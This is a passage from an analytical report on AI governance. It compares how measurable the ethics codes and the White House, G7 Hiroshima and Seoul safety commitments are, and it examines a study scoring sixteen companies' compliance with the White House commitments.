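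The average score was 0.64. Privacy scored highest, at 0.70, and sustainability lowest, at 0.56. Sustainability was the weakest principle for 35 of the 49 companies. Suzuki had expected an average below 0.5, and concluded that companies were closer to UNESCO's position than their critics suggested. He proposed that regulators could use the method to estimate how ready companies were for new rules such as the EU's AI Act.

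The results don't support that use. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean that a company has adopted 64 per cent of UNESCO's principles. Any two texts about AI will resemble each other somewhat, whatever they recommend. Without a score for comparison, such as one for an AI sales brochure, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.64 reflects shared ethics. A company's scores on the ten principles also rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.87. Suzuki takes this as a sign that the principles depend on one another, but it could equally mean that the score mostly measures how much a document sounds like an ethics guideline.

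His own observations about the texts are more informative. Most of the companies gave no clear action plan, no definition of what their principles required, and no criteria for meeting them. Microsoft was one of the few exceptions. The typical guideline was fairly similar to UNESCO's text but gave outsiders almost nothing to check.

Reading by hand can still pick up differences of this kind. Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayır (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, compared five reports from international bodies, including UNESCO's Recommendation. Two researchers coded the texts separately and agreed closely. All five reports endorsed transparency, responsibility and trustworthiness, but the bodies differed on how to achieve them. UNESCO emphasised education and training, the OECD flexible coordination among its members, and the Council of Europe human rights law. Güzelergene and colleagues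 associate the European Commission with binding regulation, which describes its wider policy better than the document in the sample, its voluntary guidelines of 2019. Still, their reading of five documents found the same split between shared values and differing conduct, which a theme count over hundreds would hide.

### Two promises with the same count

Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, could publish either of these sentences:

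> Larkfield should, when it can, publish some results of its safety tests on models.

> By 1/3/2027 Larkfield will publish all results of its 200 safety tests on each of its models.

The first commitment leaves Larkfield free to publish one flattering result, or none if it decides it can't. The second specifies an actor, an act, a scope, a date and a number, so anyone could look for the results on that date. A reader coding for themes would still record transparency and safety for both.

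Software can make the two even harder to tell apart. Before counting anything, Gornet and colleagues removed all numbers, all words of one or two letters, and the common words on a standard list, including "will", "should", "can", "when", "some", "all", "each" and "not". They also reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. The same treatment reduces both of Larkfield's sentences to the same six words: Larkfield, publish, result, safety, test, model. It removes the date, the number of tests, and the difference between "should" and "will".

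This is a sensible way to prepare texts for finding themes, since "will" and "200" don't help separate technical documents from legal ones. But it removes most of the information needed to answer the seven questions. It would also make "Larkfield will release the model" and "Larkfield will not release the model" identical.

| Method | What it measures | Larkfield's two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Theme count | whether a document mentions a value | one mark each for transparency and safety |
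| Word frequency | how often each word appears | the same six words |
| Topic clusters | which words appear in the same passages | the same cluster |
| Semantic graph | which phrases occur together more often than by chance | the same links |
| Similarity score | how close two texts are in meaning | different scores, but not for being testable |

The similarity score is the exception because the language model processes the whole sentence, including the date. But a higher score only means a closer match to the comparison text. If that text is a general statement of principle, the vague sentence could well score higher.

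### Measuring vague words

A company's privacy policy is supposed to tell customers what happens to their data, but its lawyers want the policy to cover whatever the company may do later. This conflict gave researchers a reason to measure vagueness directly. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) sorts the vague terms in 15 privacy policies into four categories.

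| Category | What the term leaves open | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | what would trigger the action | "as needed", "appropriate" |
| Generalisation | how far the statement holds | "typically", "generally", "mostly" |
| Modality | whether the action will happen | "may", "might" |
| Numeric quantifier | how many or how much | "some", "most", "certain" |

To find out which terms people considered vaguest, they showed participants pairs of statements and asked which was vaguer. They analysed the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a positive score such that

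probability that people judge A vaguer than B = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two scores. If "may" scored 3 and "generally" scored 1 (invented figures), people would pick "may" three times in four. The method turns many small comparisons into a single ranking, and Bhatia and colleagues ranked the terms both alone and in combination. They also found that vaguer statements made people less willing to share their personal information.

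Once the categories exist, anyone can use them to compare two versions of a text. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) compared Facebook's old and new privacy policies. It broke each policy into "information flows", meaning statements that some kind of data passes from one party to another, and checked each flow for vague terms. Terms such as "may" appeared in close to 45 per cent of flows in both versions, and the overall share of vague flows stayed the same. The same comparison between two editions of a company's AI policy would show whether the number of hedges had fallen.

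A word on the list isn't always vague. *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (Lebanoff and Liu, 2018) gives the example "Users may post to our website", where "may" grants permission rather than expressing uncertainty. "May" appeared 11,234 times in the charters that Gornet and colleagues collected, but the count alone doesn't show how many of those uses were permissions and how many were hedges.

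Lebanoff and Liu collected human judgments to train software to recognise vague sentences. They took 100 privacy policies and kept only the sentences that contained at least one of 40 cue words for vagueness from Bhatia and colleagues. Five paid online workers marked the vague terms in each of about 4,500 sentences and rated the sentence from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague). The average rating was 2.4. Although every sentence contained a cue word, 27 per cent were rated clear and only 22 per cent vague or extremely vague.

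The workers often disagreed. At least three of the five gave the same rating to 47 per cent of the sentences, and at least four did so for 12.5 per cent. Lebanoff and Liu consider this level of agreement reasonable for a difficult task, but it means a small difference between two documents' scores might be due to who rated them.

The workers also marked terms that are not strictly vague. Besides "may", the terms they marked most often included "personal information", "information" and "third parties". These are often general rather than vague, so counting marked terms would make a promise never to sell information to third parties look vague when it is only broad.

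A list of vague terms made for privacy policies would only partly work for AI codes. It would flag "appropriate safeguards", but it probably wouldn't include "fair" or "responsibly", so "We will develop AI responsibly" might be counted as clear. It also wouldn't flag missing details, such as a date.

### Measuring specificity in climate reports

Climate researchers have approached the problem from the other side and looked for the presence of detail. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues built a "cheap talk" index with ClimateBERT, a language model trained on texts about climate change. The software first picks out the paragraphs of a company's annual report that concern climate. It then sorts them twice, once by whether they contain a commitment or action, and once by whether they are specific. The index is

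cheap talk = commitment paragraphs without specifics / all commitment paragraphs

A report with ten commitment paragraphs, seven of them unspecific, scores 0.7 on the index. A company that makes no commitments has no score, so its silence counts neither for nor against it.

Bingler and colleagues found more cheap talk in the annual reports of large listed companies that publicly supported a voluntary climate disclosure scheme, and less in the reports of those that investor groups had pressed directly. Companies with more cheap talk also tended to have faster-growing emissions. These correlations don't show that vague promises cause emissions. They do suggest that the index captures something about conduct as well as style, because emissions are measured independently of how a company writes.

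No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied either the cheap talk index or the list of vague terms to AI codes. The index would be the better starting point because it separates commitments from other text before scoring them. It would probably rate Larkfield's dated promise as specific and the other as cheap talk, a distinction that none of the theme counts can make.

The index would have its own weaknesses. Precise but uninformative figures, such as the 41,312 hours of safety testing mentioned earlier, would raise a score. A company could also improve its score by adding precise promises about trivial things, or by deleting a vague promise without replacing it. The index does not separately test whether a promise provides for evidence or a judge, so a promise to run 200 tests in private by a fixed date might score as well as a promise to publish them.

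Validation would also be harder than it was for climate. AI companies have no equivalent of a yearly emissions figure to compare their wording with, so someone would have to score what each company did on each promise.

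## 2023 and 2024: governments obtain commitments from named companies

Most of the codes described so far set out values for a whole field or offered advice that anyone could follow. In July 2023 the US government instead asked seven companies to commit to specific actions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The G7 followed in October with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed a further set of commitments at a summit in Seoul.

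When a commitment names both companies and risks, outsiders can ask a company whether it is doing what it promised. The White House text lists the possibility that a model might copy itself among the risks companies should examine. A year later, the newsletter Transformer asked Meta whether it tested for this. Meta replied that it didn't specifically, but that it did assess its models for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor (Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). Nobody could have asked this about a principle on "safety", because it listed no specific risk and often had no signatories.

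### The White House text

In plain words, the companies agreed to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its faults, with both staff and outsiders taking part
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws
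5. develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images
6. report publicly on what their models can and can't do
7. prioritise research on risks to society
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

Each company's most testable promise was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It is therefore clear who must do what, and what evidence would show it. But it is unclear whether some releases count as "significant", such as an update that makes a chatbot faster but hardly more capable. There is no deadline, so a company that published its report eight months after the release could argue that it had kept its word. The text sets no minimum level of detail, and companies may withhold evaluations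 of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. Nobody has the job of judging the reports, although any reader can see whether one exists.

The vaguest promise is the one on societal risks, under which companies "commit generally" to things like "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". It names the companies but leaves the other six questions unanswered. Wang and colleagues had to turn the commitments into yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies, and they picked this one as the clearest example of wording too vague to apply consistently. A company might protect children by stopping its model from producing abuse material or by monitoring how young children use it, and the text doesn't specify whether doing only one of these would be enough.

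Several of the other commitments specify an action but weaken the requirement. Companies agreed to mark AI-made audio and images, but only from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". The commitment sets no date for developing that system, so a company that takes longer has fewer systems to mark. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, notes that the promise doesn't cover text, although the announcement referred more broadly to helping users know when content is AI-generated. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that, under the commitment on rewards for finding flaws, "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

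The promise to test is also weaker than the White House's announcements of it, which described testing AI systems "before their release". In the commitment itself, companies promise to develop a "red-teaming regime" for major public releases, and the word "before" appears only in the introduction. The passage on reports mentions tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", so everyone probably expected the tests to come first, but the text doesn't quite require it. It also doesn't oblige a company to act on a bad result. Ee and O'Brien point out that it doesn't connect red-team findings to the decision to release, even by requiring that senior staff see them. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

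The commitment to protect model weights, by contrast, requires definite acts that outsiders can't see. Companies must limit access to people whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats. However, the commitment applies only to "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Meta was openly releasing the weights of its models, and when Fortune (2023) asked how that fitted with the commitment, a spokesperson answered that open access lets a wide community find and fix vulnerabilities. On the wording alone, Meta had little to explain, because the commitment doesn't cover weights that a company has chosen to release. It also requires almost nothing of companies that mostly build on other people's models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend writing commitments for a particular company or role in the supply chain.

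### More powerful than what?

Under a scope clause, the July 2023 commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so none of these commitments applied to the models people were using at the time.

"Current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and nearly every strong new model will exceed it as the technology improves. If it refers to the day of each release, the clause covers only a model that takes the lead, so it never applies to a company whose models always come second.

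The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced in September that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some of them had little prospect of overtaking GPT-4, but their version of the commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models that surpass the signatory's own "current most advanced model".

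Suppose the best model from Larkfield, the invented company, scores 50 on a scale of general ability, and the industry's best scores 80. The September wording would cover a new Larkfield model that scores 70, but the July wording would not. If Larkfield then adds a cheaper model that scores 65, the September wording covers it only if "current" refers to the day Larkfield signed, when its best model scored 50. Neither version defines a scale, so if a model is better than its rivals at biology but worse at programming, readers can't tell from the text whether it is "overall more powerful".

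The September text also adds qualifications. Companies need to consider weapons, hacking and the other listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That seems sensible for an image generator, but the company decides what is relevant, and a large part of the reason for testing a model is to find out whether it has a dangerous capability. The passages on red-teaming and information sharing gained a phrase about consistency with "contractual obligations", an odd limit, since a company negotiates its own contracts.

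In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Companies intend to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, but the text does not specify which jurisdiction's regulations count. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the voluntary commitments.

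### The Hiroshima code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published on 30 October 2023, has much in common with the White House commitments. Both mention systems that "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development. They also call for insider-threat programmes as strong as the protection of a company's "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and for marks on content that identify the service or model behind it. The White House had consulted 20 governments, including the other six G7 members, while developing its commitments, so the overlap is not surprising. Inflection, one of the first companies to sign those commitments, welcomed the code for building on them and extending them beyond the US (Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*).

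The code has no signatories, although some of its sentences begin "Organizations commit to". It addresses "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems", which "may endorse" it, and *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) notes that companies had not signed on to it as they had to national commitments. Anthropic announced that the code would "inform our development and deployment practices", and *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) cites this statement as a sign of quick uptake. It would be very hard to show that the code had not informed Anthropic's practices.

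The most testable of the code's eleven actions again concerns reports. Developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". This action isn't limited to frontier models, so it covers more models than the White House version does. But it uses the word "should", sets no date, and doesn't specify how much information is meaningful.

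The vaguest wording is in the action on data, where organisations "are encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards" for privacy and intellectual property. An organisation could do nothing without breaching it. The word "appropriate" occurs about thirty times in the code's eight pages, compared with five times in the shorter White House text of July. A few uses are harmless, as in "domains of appropriate use", but most let the organisation decide whether an action applies or how far to take it.

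*Securing the Future of GenAI* considers the code more specific than many AI principles about who is responsible and what they should do. That is fair when the code is compared with the texts of 2019. The G7's guiding principles, published the same day as the code, are shorter but have nearly the same eleven headings. Both documents ask for internal testing and independent external testing, but only the code recommends testing at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment", and lists seven kinds of risk to look for, from chemical weapons to chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The code's additions mostly describe the recommended actions in more detail. They set no thresholds and don't say who should judge compliance. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* counted 12 transparency requirements in the code and 30 in the EU's AI Act. It found that such government policies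 generally "lack specificity", since they don't state how precisely developers must report figures or set standards for reporting evaluations.

The G7 governments promised to develop proposals for monitoring. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025, but the code remains voluntary, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Seoul: a document by a date

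Two days after the G7 published its code, the UK opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where four large developers agreed to let testers examine their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Outsiders learned this only through journalists. At the next summit, in Seoul, companies made a promise that anyone could check by looking it up.

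The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) reports that nine of the sixteen signatories had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

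In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA holds in full, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices". The list repeats the eight White House headings almost word for word but omits the detail beneath them. Zhipu.ai, for example, agreed to "incentivize third-party discovery" of vulnerabilities, but the White House line about bounties, contests and prizes is missing. The commitments apply to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". "Match or exceed" is wider than the July 2023 wording, though a company slightly behind the leaders could still consider itself exempt.

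The new element was a duty with a deadline. Each company undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had documents of this kind. Because the clause specifies the companies, the act and the deadline, anyone with the list of signatories can check online whether each company has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty had not.

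The vaguest clause commits companies to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to carry out the rest. Paying one extra salary a year would arguably satisfy it. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, Stein-Perlman marked this paragraph and the next as "too meta to evaluate". The next paragraph commits companies to adhere to the earlier ones and assign "sufficient resources" to the work.

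Another clause is easy to check but requires very little. Companies must explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

### Thresholds that each company sets for itself

What a framework must contain matters more than when it is published. A company must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them. It must assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so, explain how its safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, and describe what it will do if risks exceed them. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

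Unlike the White House text, the Seoul commitment links a test result to a decision. It resembles Larkfield's promise not to release any model that completes more than 20 of 200 hacking exercises, except that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own number later, or use no number at all.

The text also does not specify what the threshold should measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model must not be able to do, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. In the paper's example of a risk threshold, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

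Larkfield's limit of 20 exercises is a capability threshold, and anyone with the logs can check it. Suppose Larkfield instead sets a risk threshold, such as a limit of one percentage point on any increase in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. One expert estimates that a new model would raise the chance from 5 per cent to 5.8, and another estimates a rise to 6.5. Larkfield may release the model only if the lower estimate is right, and nobody can tell from the logs whether it is. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled kind, and they do address the harm directly, but they make it much harder for an outsider to check whether a company kept its word. The Seoul text accepts both kinds, as well as thresholds based on safeguards or on how a company deploys its model.

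A note to the text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This comes close to demanding testability, but it doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) is firmer, saying that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them, partly because companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below their own limits.

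An outsider could check that a company has thresholds, but not whether they are in the right place. A company could define "intolerable" as a catastrophe that no foreseeable model would cause, and still comply with the wording. Companies are meant to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but none of these actors has a veto. Beth Barnes, the head of the testing organisation METR, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement because many parties were agreeing to set out "red lines", though they had not agreed where to draw them. In the same announcement, Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, asked for thresholds that work across companies. Without them, two companies could get identical results from identical models and both keep their commitments, even if one released its model and the other withheld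 it.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the company's own opinion. Companies will continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". To prove a breach, an outsider would need to show that the company had thought the model too dangerous or had never made the assessment, rather than just that the model was too dangerous.

Companies also control much of the evidence. They commit to telling the public how they implement the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges for itself whether an exception applies. Companies may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. Anyone who has saved the earlier version can detect an unannounced change, which would break the commitment, but a company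 can still openly replace a strict threshold with a lax one.

Stein-Perlman still thought this was close to the best commitment available, short of every company adopting one specific framework. He considered where the thresholds lie and whether the safeguards suffice "absolutely crucial", but hard to write commitments about. He was more worried that few people read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies were following them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them closely and found the commitments too vague to determine whether companies had kept them.

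### The same acts, or only the same topics

The table puts the most testable and the vaguest clause of each text through the seven questions.

| Clause | Who acts? | What do they do? | Which systems? | By when? | What threshold? | What evidence? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: model reports | each signatory | publish a report with listed contents | significant new public releases above the scope line | no date | none | the report | nobody named |
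| White House: "protecting children" | each signatory | unclear | unclear | no date | none | none | nobody named |
| Hiroshima: transparency reports | unnamed organisations | publish a report | significant new releases of advanced systems | no date | "meaningful information" | the report | nobody named |
| Hiroshima: privacy and intellectual property | unnamed organisations | adopt safeguards of their choice | advanced systems | no date | "appropriate" | none | nobody named |
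| Seoul: safety framework | each signatory | publish a framework with thresholds | its frontier models | February 2025 | none for quality | the framework | nobody named |
| Seoul: "continually invest" | each signatory | spend on its ability to manage risk | its frontier models | "continually" | none | public information, with exceptions | nobody named |

The three texts' requirements are most similar on public reporting. The White House and Hiroshima texts list nearly the same contents for a report: evaluations, limitations, effects on society, and red-teaming results. The Seoul text repeats the White House heading on public reporting but omits the list. A company that released a major new model without publishing anything about it would breach the Seoul text, depart from the Hiroshima code and, if the model was in scope, breach the White House commitment. A thin report, or one that left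 out tests for biological weapons on safety grounds, would comply with some of the texts but not others.

The three texts agree nearly as closely on testing before release. Hiroshima and Seoul both state that testing should happen before deployment, and the White House text implies it. A company that released its most powerful model yet without any testing would have failed to meet all three. The texts agree less on whether outsiders should also test the model. The White House text calls for "independent domain experts" and the Hiroshima code for independent external testing. The Seoul paragraph on risk assessment asks companies only to "consider" results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", although the Seoul text also lists external red-teaming as a best practice. None of the three specifies how much testing is enough, so very brief testing might satisfy them.

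The White House and Hiroshima texts both describe securing model weights through a secure environment, limited access and a programme to detect insider threats, in largely the same words. The Seoul text includes investment in safeguards and "robust security controls", but not the particulars. Washington and the G7 have therefore converged on what companies should do to protect model weights, but the public can't observe whether companies do it.

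The rules for marking AI-made content differ in what they cover. The White House and Seoul texts mention only audio and visual content, so a company that marked its AI-made images and videos but not its AI-written articles would satisfy them. The Hiroshima code refers to "AI-generated content" in general but exempts whatever is not "technically feasible" to mark, which could include the articles.

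The other commitments in the three texts have little more in common than their subjects. All three texts call for companies to work toward sharing information. The White House text includes a definite commitment to establish or join a forum for shared standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Outsiders can check who belongs to it, but they can't test the sharing of information about risks in the same way, because the text provides only that such a forum "can facilitate" it. All three texts also call for AI to address the world's or society's greatest challenges. The White House examples include early cancer detection and cyber threats, the G7 examples are climate, health and education, and the Seoul text has none. Almost any company with a general-purpose chatbot could claim to meet this commitment by pointing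 to a customer who uses it for one of these purposes.

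## How far companies kept the White House commitments

The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, so for the first year journalists did most of the checking. The most thorough attempt came later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in October 2025, Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, or yes-or-no questions, and answered every one for all 16 signatories. Out of 480 possible points the companies earned 256, an average of 53 per cent. (The abstracts of the various versions give 52, 53 or 54.)

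### How the scoring worked

Each commitment had two to seven indicators, each drawn from an excerpt of its original wording. A company earned a point for an indicator if public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described. All indicators counted equally, so public reporting, with seven, had more than three times the weight of rewards for finding flaws, with two.

Wang and colleagues counted only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They collected blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards (short documents describing a model's uses and limits). Then they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator, and read the pages it linked to. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly for fairness, since this rule lets companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

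The rule also meant that news reports and whistleblower claims could not lower a company's score. In July 2024 Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI earned all three red-teaming points based on its own publications: two for its report on a later model, o1, and one for launching a network of outside testers in 2023.

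Two of the four researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent, and all four discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. As disagreements came up, they wrote more specific criteria for each indicator.

Two researchers who knew the text well agreed on 75.6 per cent of the pairs, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. Two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on half the pairs, so 75.6 per cent works out at roughly 0.5 on the chance-corrected scale where Gornet and colleagues reached 0.71. The researchers read the commitments, or the evidence for them, differently in about a quarter of the pairs, and ambiguous wording in the commitments was a core source of these disagreements.

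### One commitment, from wording to score

The commitment on model weights shows how much the scorers had to add. The White House text has three parts that can be checked separately, and the scorers made each one an indicator.

| Original wording | What the scorers required | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" | controls that protect the weights in particular | 1: two-party controls and other measures aimed at protecting weights | 0: no information about the weights of its Gemini models |
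| "a robust insider threat detection program", matching the protection of the company's most valuable secrets | a programme covering the company's models or AI services | 1: its safety policy indicates that an insider risk programme exists | 0: no clear sign of one for Gemini |
| access only for "those whose job function requires it" | limits on access to the weights in particular | 0: its policy covers access tools but doesn't tie them to weights | 1: only staff with a business need have access |
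| Score | | 67% | 33% |

The first gap in the wording was which model to assess. The commitment covers "models in scope", which the July 2023 scope clause defined as models more powerful than the industry frontier. Wang and colleagues instead scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, which they took to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Gemini 1.0 for Google. This was practical, but it meant judging some companies on models the commitment arguably didn't cover, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model.

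Next, they had to decide what "appropriately secure" required. They didn't count general good practice in cloud security, so a company that guarded all its computers well but didn't mention weights would get no credit. They were more lenient on insider threats. The wording calls for a "robust" programme as strong as the one protecting the company's trade secrets, but no outsider could measure that, so they accepted any programme that covered the company's models.

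The commitment also has no deadline, required form of evidence or designated judge. The scorers chose the cut-off date and the rule about companies' own publications, and judged compliance themselves. They also counted each part as a third of the score, although a company that left its weights on an open server would presumably have failed the whole commitment.

Applying the criteria took judgement, even though they were written down. Google's point for limiting access was based on a general document about how it protects its production services. Cohere had published a very similar statement, that only employees who needed it for their role could reach its "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools". Cohere got no point, because access to cloud infrastructure isn't the same as access to model weights. That reasoning seems to apply to Google too, which would then have scored zero.

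### Which companies did best

The table gives each company's points from the full table of scores. The last column shows how many of the three points for weight security each company earned.

| Company | Signed | Points, out of 30 | Score | Weight security, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% | 2 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% | 2 |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% | 1 |
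| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% | 2 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% | 0 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 47% | 3, by default |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% | 0 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40% | 0 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0 |
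| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% | 0 |

(The text of the published paper puts Palantir and Scale AI at 37 per cent each, but only the figures in the table add up to its average.)

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments fitted its business better.

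These two patterns are really the same one, because the July group is the six forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to have made a difference by itself. Forum membership did earn points directly, because the scorers accepted it as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. But leaving those two out only narrows the gap between members and non-members from 34 percentage points to 30, so most of the gap has some other cause.

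### Which commitments did worst

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

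Several of these figures, most clearly the high score for marking content, depend on how the scorers handled promises that didn't apply to a company. Eight of the 16 companies had flagship models that produced no audio or images, and the scorers gave them all four points by default. The other eight still averaged about 84 per cent. Apple, one of those eight, scored zero because it had announced that it would label AI-made images but had given no evidence of doing so.

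The average score for weight security is either 17 or 23 per cent, depending on how Palantir is scored. Palantir doesn't appear to develop frontier models, so it gets all three points by default in the full table, which brings the average to 23 per cent. The better-known figure of 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero, counts Palantir as having earned nothing. The lower figure better describes what companies disclosed, because only five of them earned any points on evidence. Meta got no default points for Llama 3.3, even though the commitment covers only unreleased weights and Meta had released that model's weights for anyone to download. A zero is defensible because Meta did have to protect the weights before release, but it is little evidence of how Meta guarded anything that was still secret.

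The average score of 34 per cent for rewarding people who find flaws is probably too low. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", so doing either would keep the promise. But the scorers made each alternative a separate indicator. Google got half marks because it had only extended an existing programme to AI, and Inflection got half marks because it had no existing programme to extend. If either alternative earns full marks, eight companies get full marks and the average rises to 50 per cent.

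These adjustments barely change the overall result. The average is about 51 per cent after removing the default points for marking content and weight security and merging the two bounty indicators into one. The overall average is less sensitive to these scoring choices than the scores for single commitments are.

The companies scored nearly the same on some indicators. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their products can do. All 16 also earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had agreed to let the institute test their models, earned the point for sharing information with the government. The scorers gave no credit for testimony to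 Congress or for selling AI systems to federal agencies.

### What a zero can mean

A company that did everything but published nothing scores zero, the same as one that did nothing. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, locks its weights in a guarded building, while a rival keeps its own on a shared drive. If neither has written about it, both score zero on all three indicators. If the rival then says on its website that it strictly limits access to its weights, it may score higher than Larkfield without changing its security.

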